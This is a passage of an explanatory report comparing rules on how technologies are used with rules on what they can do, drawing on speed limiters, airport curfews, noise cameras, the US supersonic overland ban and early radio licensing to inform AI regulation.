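# Regulating how AI is used instead of what it can do: lessons from past limits on the use of technologies

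## What it means to regulate use instead of capability

A government can limit the harm a technology does by restricting how people use it or by restricting the technology itself. A *use rule* leaves the technology legal but limits when, where, for what purpose or with what effect people may use it. A *capability rule* restricts making or owning a technology, or what the technology can do, regardless of its use. Legislators now face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI), and advocates on several sides cite how governments handled earlier technologies.

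### Speed limits and speed limiters

A speed limit regulates use. Anyone may buy a car that can reach 200 km/h, but driving it at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is an offence.

European trucks are also subject to a capability rule. *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992) required member states to keep the heaviest trucks off the road unless a device limited them to 90 km/h, and the heaviest buses unless one limited them to 100 km/h. The Council reasoned that a truck needs a powerful engine to climb hills, but on level ground the same engine can push it to speeds that its brakes and tyres cannot handle. The European Union's *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) extended the requirement to smaller buses and to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The Council left each country's speed limits in place, and these are still needed because a truck that cannot exceed 90 km/h can still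 pass a school at 80.

Intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes compulsory, falls between the two. The system reads road signs or map data and alerts a driver who exceeds the limit. All new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 have had to carry it. Manufacturers can use a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, or automatic slowing, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Drivers can ignore the warnings, override the pedal or the automatic slowing by pressing a little harder, or switch the system off until the next start. The regulation prohibits a version that would make speeding impossible. Its recitals (the reasons that legislators attach to an EU law), which the legal collection Lexaris reproduces, give false warnings,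 bad weather and conflicting road markings as grounds for the off switch. The device may have the limit wrong in such conditions.

Some American states now impose a capability rule on drivers who have broken the use rule, the speed limit. Since 1 July 2026 judges in Virginia have been able to order a speed-limiting device for drivers convicted of exceeding 100 mph. At a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver pushed the accelerator to the floor and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. In New York City, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"*, a driver caught speeding 16 times in 12 months must fit such a device for at least a year. The trade magazine Land Line reports that Washington State's law, which starts in January 2029, will allow three overrides a month.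 Use rules and capability rules are therefore the ends of a range, and a law's place on it depends on how much choice the driver keeps.

### What an inspector has to see

Use rules come in three forms, which restrict where and when a technology is used, what it is used for, or its measured effect. The form determines what an inspector must observe to prove a breach.

Sydney Airport's night curfew restricts the use of aircraft by place and time. It limits flights between 11pm and 6am, and its purpose, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Airport Curfews* (2013), is to reduce night-time aircraft noise for nearby communities. The airport stays open, but the curfew restricts the types of aircraft that may fly, the runways they may use and the number of flights. For example, international passenger aircraft may make up to 24 landings a week between 5am and 6am, with no more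 than five on any one day, according to the department's *The curfew*, which puts the fine for a breach at over $1.1 million. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know the time, the aircraft's identity, the runway and the number of flights so far.

The curfew is also a *proxy rule*, meaning that it limits something easy to observe (the hour of a flight) instead of the harm itself (noise in people's bedrooms). Speed limits are proxy rules too, since the harm they are meant to prevent is crashes. A proxy rule is easy to enforce, but it prohibits some acts that do little harm and allows others that do more. A fairly quiet jet can breach the curfew by taking off at 11.05pm, while a louder one can lawfully take off ten minutes earlier. The Sydney rules reduce this mismatch by sorting aircraft by type, but they don't remove it.

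Rules about purpose are harder to police, as British "red diesel" shows. The red diesel rule is for tax rather than preventing harm, but the enforcement problem is the same. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), charges a reduced duty on diesel for certain machines doing certain jobs. *Using rebated fuels in vehicles and machines (Excise Notice 75)* sets out the details. A tractor taking a farm's produce to market may use red diesel. A truck making the same trip may not, because HMRC does not count a vehicle built mainly to carry goods as agricultural, whatever its load. HMRC and the vehicle licensing agency had to negotiate a memorandum with five farming, forestry and horticultural bodies to settle what "purposes relating to agriculture" covers.

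Officers cannot tell what fuel is being used for by looking at it, so the law requires reduced-duty diesel to contain a dye and chemical markers. Officers may sample any tank, and HMRC explains that a marker in road fuel is conclusive proof of a breach, for which they can seize the vehicle. That is enough for a family car, but some machines may lawfully burn marked fuel for one job and not the next. For those, the marker proves much less, and the officer has to find out what the machine was last used for.

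New York City's noise limits for vehicles are a *performance standard*, a rule that limits a measured harm and lets the regulated party choose how to meet the limit. An owner can replace the muffler, drive more gently or leave the horn alone. The inspector must measure the noise as it happens and tie it to one vehicle, which is difficult when the vehicle is gone in seconds. The New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *Noise Code* page cites this short duration as the obstacle for inspectors in the field. An opinion article in Streetsblog said that under 1 percent of noise complaints led to a summons.

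The city enforces its noise limit with cameras. When a noise camera's microphones pick up a sound above the threshold, which Streetsblog gives as 85 decibels, a panoramic camera marks the source and a second camera reads the licence plate. The New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *2025 Annual Report for Noise Camera Enforcement Program* (2025) records 15,994 such events from 12 cameras and 1,691 summonses, about 11% of the events. Staff and equipment cost roughly $602,000, or about $356 a summons. The city imposed $1.47 million in penalties, of which vehicle owners paid $308,229. The law behind the programme called for at least 25 cameras by September 2025, subject to funding, which was never provided. New York's standard is tied much more closely to the harm than Sydney's curfew is, but enforcing it requires instruments, calibration and eight inspectors for a dozen street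 corners.

### Why a legislator might choose either

Aircraft noise and roaring mufflers are *externalities*, harms that fall on people who are not party to the activity. The airline and its passengers agree to a flight that suits them both, while the family under the flight path has no say and gets no compensation. Ordinary buying and selling will not correct this, because the people who decide whether to fly are not the ones losing sleep. This is the standard argument for having some kind of law, but it does not by itself favour rules on use or rules on capability.

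A use rule is attractive because it targets the harm and keeps the benefits. Sydney's airport curfew, for example, restricts flights at night but leaves the airport open all day. A capability rule is blunter, because the same ability usually serves good and bad ends. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, give the example of an AI system that uses the same skill to write a fraudulent email and honest advertising copy. Removing that skill would prevent both. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the risk that restricting a capability reduces legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. They nonetheless think such restrictions are justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and legislators can target the restriction narrowly.

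A capability rule usually leaves a government with fewer parties to watch. The European truck directive allows only approved workshops to install limiters, so a government can check the workshops without following every driver. The Council also insisted on tamper-resistant devices, because a limiter that drivers could defeat would serve no purpose. Having fewer parties to watch makes violations easier to catch, and Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. A heavy fine is therefore a weak deterrent when inspectors almost never see the offence.

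The other advantage of a capability rule is that it acts before the harm, whereas most use rules are enforced only after somebody has broken them. That delay is tolerable for a noisy car. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention matters more when nobody can reverse the damage, as with a physical injury or a corrupted election, or when the damage arrives too fast for any remedy. They also say prevention has a drawback, since legislators must predict the harm and may ban too much.

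Both kinds of rule can lead to *displacement*, in which a restricted activity shifts to an unrestricted purpose, place or user. A driver who learns where the noise cameras are can take another street. A capability rule that binds only established companies can send customers elsewhere. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can easily enter a market, the activity may move to less scrupulous providers.

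### The same choice for AI

An AI *model* is the core software that produces text, images, predictions or other outputs. It consists largely of numbers, called *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of American state bills, distinguishes the model from the AI *system*, the finished product that combines one or more models with an interface, guardrails and other software. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the one that uses a system on customers, staff or the public, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. One company can be both, as Google is when it trains models and offers them to the public in its Gemini app.

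A *hosted model* runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users reach it over the internet, so the host can record what they ask and cut them off. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines. After the download, the developer can't see what people do with their copies or recall them.

A law that makes developers liable for fraud by their users looks like a use rule, but Truth on the Market points out that in practice it forces developers to change how they build their systems. Capability rules for AI often use capability as a proxy for risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the capabilities of the most advanced models are easier to evaluate than the risk they pose, which also depends on how many people want to misuse them and how well society has prepared. Limits on computer chips are less direct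 still, because they use computing power as a proxy for capability. Curl and Rozenshtein note that this stops working if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how it is made, and that they should treat AI the same way. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial stake in the question, but the argument has wider support. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, wants the law to judge AI by its conduct. Critics at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would instead regulate the large developers as companies.

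The historical half of Perault's claim is too simple. European trucks have carried speed limiters since the 1990s, and a manufacturer must get official approval of a new car's design, including its brakes and tyres, before selling it. Even with a technology as familiar as the car, governments regulate both how people drive it and how companies make it. A better question is whether use rules worked where governments relied on them, and there is enough historical evidence to answer it.

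### How to judge a use rule

*Effectiveness* means how much a rule reduced the harm it targeted, after subtracting harm that moved to other uses or places. Suppose noise complaints on one street fall from 100 a month to 60, but complaints on the next street rise by 25 because drivers changed their route. The rule has cut complaints by 15 a month overall. Evidence of reduced harm is scarcer than evidence of enforcement activity. New York's noise-camera report gives totals for events, summonses and dollars, but these can't establish whether the streets got quieter.

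*Durability* means how long a rule stayed in force and whether legislators could revise it when the facts changed. A rule can stay in force for a long time without being easy to revise. It may last because it works, or because nobody has a strong enough reason to reopen it after the technology has changed, so longevity alone doesn't show that a rule is good.

*Cost* covers both the money that governments and regulated parties spend and the worthwhile activity that the rule prevents. Spending is easier to estimate because it appears in budgets. Nobody records the flights that airlines never scheduled or the products that companies never developed, so estimates of lost activity need more caution.

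The evidence comes from six use rules. In each case the activity harmed third parties, or threatened to, and the technology stayed legal. The rules take different forms. The ban on supersonic flight over land restricted location, using speed as a proxy for noise. Radio licences govern location and transmitting power. Livestock antibiotics and the CFC gases in spray cans were each banned for one purpose. Governments later limited CFC production as well, so that case allows a comparison between a use rule and the capability rule that followed it. Police facial recognition and driverless cars are already AI systems. Their records are much shorter, but they require less extrapolation from older technologies.

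The six cases are a biased sample because they all concern technologies that governments were willing to leave in circulation. They cannot show that governments usually do so. The sample excludes nuclear weapons, which Curl and Rozenshtein cite as a harm with no defence, where the only workable protection is to limit who has them. Even if use rules had worked well in all six cases, that would support such rules only for similar kinds of harm.

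## The ban on supersonic flight over land, 1973 to 2026

Since 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. Supersonic aircraft stayed legal. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers to the American east coast for more than 25 years, crossing the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound and slowing down before it reached land. The ban, now section 91.817 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, uses speed as a proxy for noise. In July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a limit on the noise itself.

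### How a sonic boom reaches the ground

A flying aircraft pushes air aside, creating pressure waves that spread at the speed of sound, about 760 mph near the ground and about 660 mph in the colder air where jets cruise. When the aircraft flies slower than sound, the waves travel ahead of it, so a listener hears it approach. At higher speeds, it outruns its own waves, which pile up into shock waves, or nearly instantaneous jumps in pressure.

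The nose, wings, engines and tail of a supersonic aircraft each make a shock wave. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA notice that proposes to repeal the ban, explains that these waves merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. The pressure at the ground jumps within about three to six milliseconds, and people hear a sound like a crack or a clap of thunder.

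An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays above Mach 1 (the speed of sound in the surrounding air), not only when it "breaks the sound barrier". Its shock waves trail behind it and sweep along the ground like a boat's wake along a riverbank, and each person on the route hears the boom as they pass. The affected strip is roughly a mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude. An aircraft flying 2,400 miles across the United States at supersonic speed and 50,000 feet would therefore expose about 120,000 square miles to the boom, an area the size of New Mexico. Airport noise falls on towns that have an airport, but most of the people under a supersonic route would live hundreds of miles from either end of it.

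Engineers measure the strength of a boom by its *overpressure*, the peak rise above normal air pressure, usually given in the United States in pounds per square foot (psf). A strong airliner boom adds only 2 psf to the normal pressure of about 2,100, but the rise is so sudden that it can startle people and rattle windows.

### Oklahoma City, 1964

The United States was planning its own supersonic airliner in the early 1960s, and the FAA wanted to know whether cities would tolerate its sonic booms. From February to July 1964, Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, normally eight a day. The planned overpressures were about 1 to 2 pounds per square foot, with the stronger booms in the later weeks. Time's *Aviation Boom Town*, written during the tests, reported that 750,000 people were under the flights, that one woman blamed the booms for shrinking her furniture, and that somebody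 threatened to bomb the mayor.

During the six months of flights, the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times each (Borsky, 1965, *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*). Many said the booms interrupted their ordinary activities, and some were annoyed, but the great majority thought they could learn to live with them. According to We Are The Mighty's *That Time the Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*, 73% said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely and 25% said they could not. Only about 3% complained by telephone, letter or lawsuit.

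Both sides could use these figures. Supporters of the airliner had a majority of nearly three to one, while opponents could point out that a quarter of 750,000 people is almost 190,000 in one city, and that a national network would cross hundreds of cities. The test conditions were also fairly favourable to the airliner. The jets flew by day, and Oklahoma City had a large FAA centre and an Air Force base, so its residents were probably more tolerant of aircraft than most Americans.

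About 3% of residents complained about the booms, but about 25% told interviewers that they could not live with them. A regulator who counted only letters and telephone calls would have missed most of the opposition. Any rule that relies on complaints to measure harm could undercount it in the same way.

### Why the FAA limited speed instead of noise

Congress made the FAA responsible for controlling sonic booms in 1968. The agency proposed the ban in April 1970 and adopted it in March 1973. It said it was limiting speed because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and because the technology of the time could not monitor or control booms well enough to enforce such a level.

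The Oklahoma City results showed how many people objected to a certain number of booms at a certain strength, but they did not identify a threshold below which objections stopped. Any limit the FAA chose would therefore have been a judgement about how many objections were too many.

A noise limit would also have been hard to enforce, because it would have required instruments along thousands of miles of route. Temperature and wind change the strength of a boom from place to place, so a microphone in one town is a poor guide to the pressure in the next. Speed is easier to check because the aircraft's own instruments show it and radar can confirm it. The FAA concluded that it had to control the boom at its source.

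The agency also said in 1973 that it did not object to supersonic speed itself. It expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created special flight authorisations partly so that someone could demonstrate this. But the rule had no review date and set no noise limit for manufacturers to design to, so supersonic flight over land remained illegal even for an aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear.

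The ban succeeded in preventing the harm. FAA officials say it effectively eliminated the potential for booms from civil aircraft over the country. No airline had flown supersonically over the United States before 1973, so the benefit was in preventing future booms, and there is no earlier level of harm for comparison.

Some of the harm did move. Concorde obeyed the ban by staying subsonic over land, but people on the coast still heard booms from its flights outside American territory. Most were *secondary* booms, which travel up from the aircraft or bounce up off the sea, then bend back down from the upper atmosphere. They are much quieter than direct booms and can be hard to notice outdoors, but they carry a long way and can make a house vibrate. In 1978 the FAA prohibited flights to and from American airports from causing booms that reach the United States, wherever the aircraft is. In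 1980 government researchers in New England matched their pressure recordings to Concorde's timetable and radar tracks.

### Half a century of revisions

The 1978 amendment was the last change the FAA made to where civil aircraft may fly supersonically. According to the history in the FAA notice, regulators kept revisiting supersonic flight, but nearly always to address other questions.

| Year | Step | Effect on the overland ban |
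| --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | FAA sets take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft, exempting existing Concordes, and prohibits booms from offshore flights | Extends it to cover the coast |
| 1986 | FAA asks for information on supersonic engines, noise and cost | None |
| 1990 | FAA proposes to hold supersonic aircraft to the airport noise limits for ordinary jets | None; FAA withdraws the proposal in 1994 |
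| 2008 | FAA updates its policy: future supersonic aircraft must meet the same airport limits as ordinary jets | None |
| 2018 | Congress tells the FAA to lead on standards for supersonic aircraft | None |
| 2020 | FAA proposes airport noise limits for some new supersonic aircraft | None |
| 2021 | FAA simplifies applications for special flight authorisations | None |
| 2025 | President Trump orders the FAA to repeal the ban | Starts the repeal process |

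Take-off and landing noise was the easier problem, because the FAA already had limits, measuring points and test procedures for ordinary jets, but the agency still made little progress. It withdrew the 1990 proposal because it wanted more research. The 2020 proposal covered aircraft up to 150,000 pounds and Mach 1.8, and FAA (2020) stated that supersonic flight over land would remain prohibited. The agency then put its effort into an international standard at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel. An ICAO committee endorsed limits for take-off and landing in February 2025. ICAO doesn't expect to finish a standard for booms in cruise until 2031.

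AIN's *While Welcomed, Supersonic NPRM Draws Industry Caution* (2019) reported that most industry groups saw a need for rulemaking, though some feared that the FAA's proposal that year would amount to a ban on supersonic testing and others wanted more protection for other operators. Regular reviews of the overland ban were not due to begin until December 2020, when it had been in force for 47 years. Flying's *FAA Initiates Rulemaking on Supersonic Flights* describes a plan for the FAA to consider every two years from then whether new technology justified amending the ban.

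The special authorisations were meant to produce the evidence for a revision, but the FAA has granted only four. Scaled Composites received one in 2003 for SpaceShipOne, a private spacecraft, and Gulfstream received one in 2010 to test a business jet. Boom Supersonic, which wants to build an airliner, received one in 2024 for its XB-1 demonstrator, and Hermeus received the fourth in 2026 for an uncrewed aircraft. Each authorisation covers a named aircraft in a limited test area, so no airline could have used one to carry passengers. The FAA estimates that an application takes a company 540 hours and costs it about $111,000, and that processing it costs the agency another $59,000. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FAA adopted an exclusion in August 2026 that may let some test flights go ahead without a full environmental assessment.

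Congress regulated the noise of ordinary jets around airports differently. The FAA sorts large jets into numbered stages, with higher numbers for quieter aircraft. The Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 required airlines to stop flying Stage 2 jets above 75,000 pounds by the end of 1999, and in return it restricted airports' power to impose curfews and bans. An airport that wants to limit Stage 3 aircraft needs the agreement of the affected airlines or the approval of the FAA, which refused Burbank, California, a night curfew in 2009. Airlines got one national rule in place of many local ones, and the dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws involves a similar trade. The FAA has estimated that about 7 million Americans lived with significant aircraft noise in the mid-1970s and about 400,000 four decades later. Airlines would have bought some quieter jets without the Act, but it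 set a deadline, and the FAA has since raised the standard for new large jets to Stage 5. The supersonic rule had no comparable way to tighten or loosen as aircraft changed.

### What the FAA proposed in July 2026

The 2025 executive order gave the FAA 180 days, until 3 December 2025, to repeal the ban, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months late. The proposal would turn the proxy rule into a performance standard, allowing a civil aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over land if the surface overpressure from both direct and secondary booms stayed at or below 0.11 psf.

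NASA usually puts Concorde's sonic boom at 1.94 psf, at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet, which is near the top of the range in the Oklahoma City tests. The proposed limit of 0.11 psf is about one-eighteenth of that, a difference of about 25 decibels in peak pressure. Concorde could not have met it without flying far more slowly.

The FAA based the number on existing measurements rather than a new survey of what people will accept. It used the 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England and a later NASA project that measured what reached the ground when a direct boom did not. The agency decided that at about 0.11 psf, only faint rumbles and secondary booms that nobody could hear remained. It said it still lacked the data to set a tolerable level of boom, so it answered the first problem of 1973 by setting the limit where there is practically no boom.

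This strictness excludes one promising technology. NASA's X-59 research aircraft has a long, thin shape that keeps its shock waves from merging, so people hear a soft thump instead of a bang. The FAA wants more evidence on such designs and would not allow them over land if the thump exceeded 0.11 psf.

#### Mach cutoff

The agency expects the first operators to rely on a flying technique called *Mach cutoff*. It exploits the fact that sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. Take an aircraft flying at Mach 1.1 in still air:

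1. At cruising altitude sound travels at about 660 mph, so the aircraft moves at about 726 mph and creates shock waves.
2. The shock waves travel forwards and down into warmer air. The lower part of each wave is in warmer air than the upper part and moves faster, so the wave's path bends away from the ground.
3. At a height of roughly 13,000 feet, in average conditions, the local speed of sound reaches 726 mph. There the path becomes horizontal, and the wave turns back up.
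4. Below that height only a weak disturbance continues, which physicists call an evanescent wave, and it fades on the way down. NASA researchers described what reaches the ground as a low rumble at the level of background street noise.

At Mach 1.3 the same aircraft would fly at about 858 mph, which is faster than sound travels even at the surface, so the wave would never bend enough to turn back and the boom would reach the ground. Wind also matters, because the outcome depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground. With a 70 mph tailwind, the aircraft at Mach 1.1 covers the ground at nearly 800 mph and its boom reaches the surface. Mountains and high plains reduce the margin further. The safe speed therefore varies along the route and from day to day.

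Boom Supersonic demonstrated Mach cutoff with its XB-1 in February 2025. The technique gives up much of the speed that makes supersonic travel attractive. Ignoring take-off and landing, an ordinary airliner at 560 mph needs about 4.3 hours to cover 2,400 miles. The same trip would take about 3.3 hours at Mach 1.1 and about 1.8 hours at Concorde's Mach 2, so Mach cutoff would save about one hour, compared with two and a half at Concorde's speed.

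#### How operators would show compliance

An operator would have to prove that its aircraft can stay within the limit. At first this would mean flying over microphones, but once enough test data existed, a validated computer model could replace some of the flights. The operator would also have to prove that it can stay within the limit on ordinary days. For Mach cutoff, it might have to name its weather source and the model that predicts the boom, and explain how it would keep the crew below the maximum speed. If the FAA were satisfied, it would issue a finding with conditions attached, and the operator would need no further approval for each flight or route. The agency estimates that the paperwork would cost each operator about $19,000 once, instead of $111,000 for each year's special authorisation. It could not estimate the cost of the equipment and techniques.

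On a normal day, an inspector could check a flight's speed against the speed the approved model allowed in that weather, and nobody would measure the pressure under every flight. The performance standard would probably work as a speed limit again, but the limit would change with the atmosphere and be based on a measured harm. The FAA also asked the public whether it should review only the test method. That would make the rule cheaper, but everyday operations, the part most likely to go wrong, would go unchecked.

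### The objections, and where the rule stands

Acousticians have criticised the use of overpressure to measure sonic booms because it records only the peak of the pressure wave. How loud a boom seems also depends on how quickly the pressure rises, how long it lasts and which frequencies it contains. De Vries (2026) reports in *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* that experts convened by ICAO in 2014 considered about 70 ways of measuring booms and set overpressure aside early. NASA researchers concluded in 2016 that overpressure alone was not adequate to describe Mach cutoff. Many acousticians prefer perceived level, a scale weighted to match human hearing.

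This criticism is scientifically sound, but it matters less at 0.11 psf than it would at a higher limit, because different measures will mostly agree when almost no boom reaches the ground. The choice of unit will matter more if the FAA later raises the limit to allow quieter booms such as the X-59's, since two booms with the same peak pressure can then sound quite different. A manufacturer that had designed to the first unit might have to redesign its aircraft.

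The environmental groups Earthjustice and Sierra Club asked the FAA in August 2026 to keep the ban. They argue that shock waves disturb people and wildlife for tens of miles on either side of a flight path, that supersonic aircraft burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary ones, and that the benefits would go to the wealthiest travellers. The first argument applies only if booms reach the ground, which the proposal would prohibit, so its strength depends on how reliable Mach cutoff is. The fuel argument applies either way. The 1973 rule was meant to limit noise, but it also prevented the emissions from an overland supersonic fleet. The new rule would limit only overpressure, so it would allow those emissions.

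The most practical objection came from the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union. According to Avi-Go's *FAA Proposed Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Technical Criticism Over Sonic-Boom Standard*, the union doubts that an airliner can maintain Mach cutoff for a whole flight, because temperature, wind and atmospheric layers all alter the boom's path. AIN's *FAA's Supersonic Proposal Draws Praise and Protest* (2020) reported that the union supported the 2020 proposal on airport noise, which required nothing so difficult of crews.

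The proposal does not cover *focus booms*, a gap that bears on the pilots' point. When an aircraft accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply, it can concentrate its shock waves into a boom that is louder than the one in steady flight. The FAA decided not to regulate these booms for now, reasoning that they are brief, affect a small area, and can be managed through gentler manoeuvres and careful planning.

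The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that campaigns for deregulation, supported the repeal but told the FAA that the final rule should be more permissive.

The comment period closed on 17 August 2026. Avi-Go's *FAA Adopts Air Force Categorical Exclusion to Streamline Environmental Review* reported 488 comments in the docket a week later, and de Vries found no final rule on 27 August. Until the FAA issues one, the 1973 ban remains in force. Even after it does, airlines could not sell tickets for supersonic flights yet, because the FAA must also set take-off and landing limits before it can certify a supersonic airliner. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) reported that the FAA planned to propose those limits later in 2026 and to finish both rules by mid-2027.

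Congress may act first. H.R. 3410, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight without a special authorisation as long as no sonic boom reaches the ground. The House of Representatives passed it in March 2026. As of July, when DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) appeared, the bill was awaiting action in the Senate, where it has sponsors from both parties. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A statute would be harder for a later administration to undo than an FAA rule. The bill is looser than the FAA's proposal on one point, because it does not define what counts as no boom at the ground.

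### Did the ban stop an industry?

The case that the ban was costly comes mainly from *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. The paper argues that the ban kept a supersonic industry from developing in two ways. First, manufacturers lost most of their potential customers, since American airlines fly nearly seven domestic passenger flights for every international one. Second, they lost the easiest product to start with, a supersonic business jet for flights over land. New technologies often begin as expensive products for a few rich buyers and become cheaper as makers gain experience.

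The dates do not fit the claim well for large airliners. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in March 1971, two years before the FAA adopted the ban. The FAA had already proposed it in April 1970, so everyone involved knew that overland routes were in doubt, which probably made the project harder to defend. But opponents in Congress also attacked its cost to taxpayers and its effect on the environment. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, again before the final rule. Oil prices then rose about fourfold in the winter of 1973–74, which hurt Concorde far more than the Boeing 747 because Concorde burned so much fuel.

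Concorde, the only Western supersonic airliner to reach the market, is the best test of whether such planes could make money where they were legal. The ban still let it cross the North Atlantic, which has many wealthy business travellers on both sides. By Dourado and Hammond's figures, it made 81,000 flights in 27 years, or about eight a day, and an average return ticket cost more than $15,000 in 2016 money. Britain and France never recovered its development costs. Dourado and Hammond call it an inevitable commercial failure and blame the governments that designed it for prestige. If they are right, the ban can't be the main reason it failed.

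The Soviet case is weaker evidence about private markets, because a state airline was flying an unreliable aircraft. The Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, where no ban applied. It made 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months before a fatal crash on a test flight ended the service. The case does show that permission to fly over land was not enough to keep a supersonic service running.

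The argument is stronger for business jets. Their buyers care less about fuel and ticket prices, and the jets seldom fly over oceans. Gulfstream told the FAA in 2011 that only a quarter of small civil aircraft operations took place over water and that ending the ban was required for success. In a survey of business jet operators that Dourado and Hammond cite, most put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero with the ban and 50% without it. Their paper also lists seven sales forecasts, and the six that specify a period imply 18 to 45 aircraft a year. Companies that hoped to build such jets produced several of these estimates, and survey answers don't commit operators to buy. Still, a 2001 National Research Council committee, which wasn't selling jets, also judged overland flight essential and expected at least 200 sales in ten years.

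The history of Aerion, one of the start-ups that Dourado and Hammond considered realistic, fits both explanations. It planned a supersonic business jet that would use Mach cutoff over land, and it closed in 2021 because it could not raise the money to build it. Investors may have refused because the aircraft's main use was illegal in its largest market, or because a new jet and engine cost billions of dollars regardless of the law.

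Boom Supersonic's experience since the 2025 order supports the second reading, at least for airliners. The company's timetable has slipped even though repeal is in sight. Its Overture airliner is meant to carry 64 to 80 passengers and enter service in 2029. United Airlines has agreed to buy some, but its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that 2029 was "not going to happen" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom did not run the core of its prototype engine until November (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026), and it intends to sell the same core for power generation.

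Fuel and development costs would probably have kept the fleet of supersonic airliners small even without the ban, but the ban may well have prevented a modest market in supersonic business jets. It also removed a reason to make sonic booms quieter, because quieter aircraft would still have been subject to the speed limit. The effect on research is impossible to measure, though the four special authorisations issued in 53 years suggest that few companies thought it worth trying.

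The FAA could have reduced this cost without exposing anyone to a sonic boom. The measurements behind the 0.11 psf limit date from 1980 and from a 2016 NASA report, so the agency had the data for a strict noise limit at least ten years before it proposed one. It made the proposal only when a president gave it a deadline.

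## Radio spectrum: who may transmit, where and how loudly

American law has limited the use of radio transmitters since 1912, and the limits have changed far more often than the ban on supersonic flight. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now sets them for everything from 50,000-watt broadcasting stations to garage-door openers. In most cases anyone may own a transmitter, and the FCC controls the frequency, place and power at which they use it. The agency found such limits hard to enforce on Wi-Fi routers, and it began to regulate what owners could make the devices do.

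### Interference as an externality

A receiver picks up every signal that reaches its antenna on the chosen frequency. It can make out one station only if that station's signal arrives much more strongly than the rest. In open space, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. So a listener 10 km from one station and 100 km from an equally powerful one on the same frequency receives the nearer station 100 times as strongly and does not notice the other. A listener 50 km from both stations cannot hear either one clearly.

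If the second station doubles its power, it gains listeners at the edge of its area, and the first station, which had no say, loses some at the edge of its own. The first station's obvious defence is to double its power too. Both then reach the same listeners as before, but with larger electricity bills and more interference for a third station further away.

The interference a station causes also depends on the time of day. After dark, the upper atmosphere reflects AM broadcasts back to the ground hundreds of miles away, so many American AM stations must cut their power or go off the air at sunset.

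### The breakdown of 1926

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 with ships and telegraph operators in mind. Anyone who wanted to transmit needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but a federal appeals court held in 1923 that the Secretary had no power to refuse one. Herbert Hoover, Secretary during the first broadcasting boom, relied on assigning frequencies and hours that most stations agreed to respect.

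Zenith, a radio manufacturer with a station in Chicago, broke the limits in its licence. The licence gave it two hours a week on a frequency it shared with a Denver station, so it moved without permission to one that the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted and lost in April 1926, because the judge found nothing in the Radio Act of 1912 that let the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, impose such limits. The Justice Department came to the same view in July, and Hoover stopped trying to impose them.

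Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, according to the Supreme Court in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Existing stations changed frequency, raised their power and extended their hours as they pleased. The Court wrote that with so many stations broadcasting, none could be heard.

Congress passed a new Radio Act in February 1927. The act set up a Federal Radio Commission, which granted licences where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Each licence fixed a station's frequency, location, power and hours. A broadcaster's licence ran for at most three years, and the holder had to give up any claim to own the frequency. In 1928 the commission moved most stations to new frequencies and reserved 40 "clear channels", on each of which only one high-power station broadcast at night. The Communications Act of 1934 transferred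 these powers to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), along with control of interstate telephone and telegraph services.

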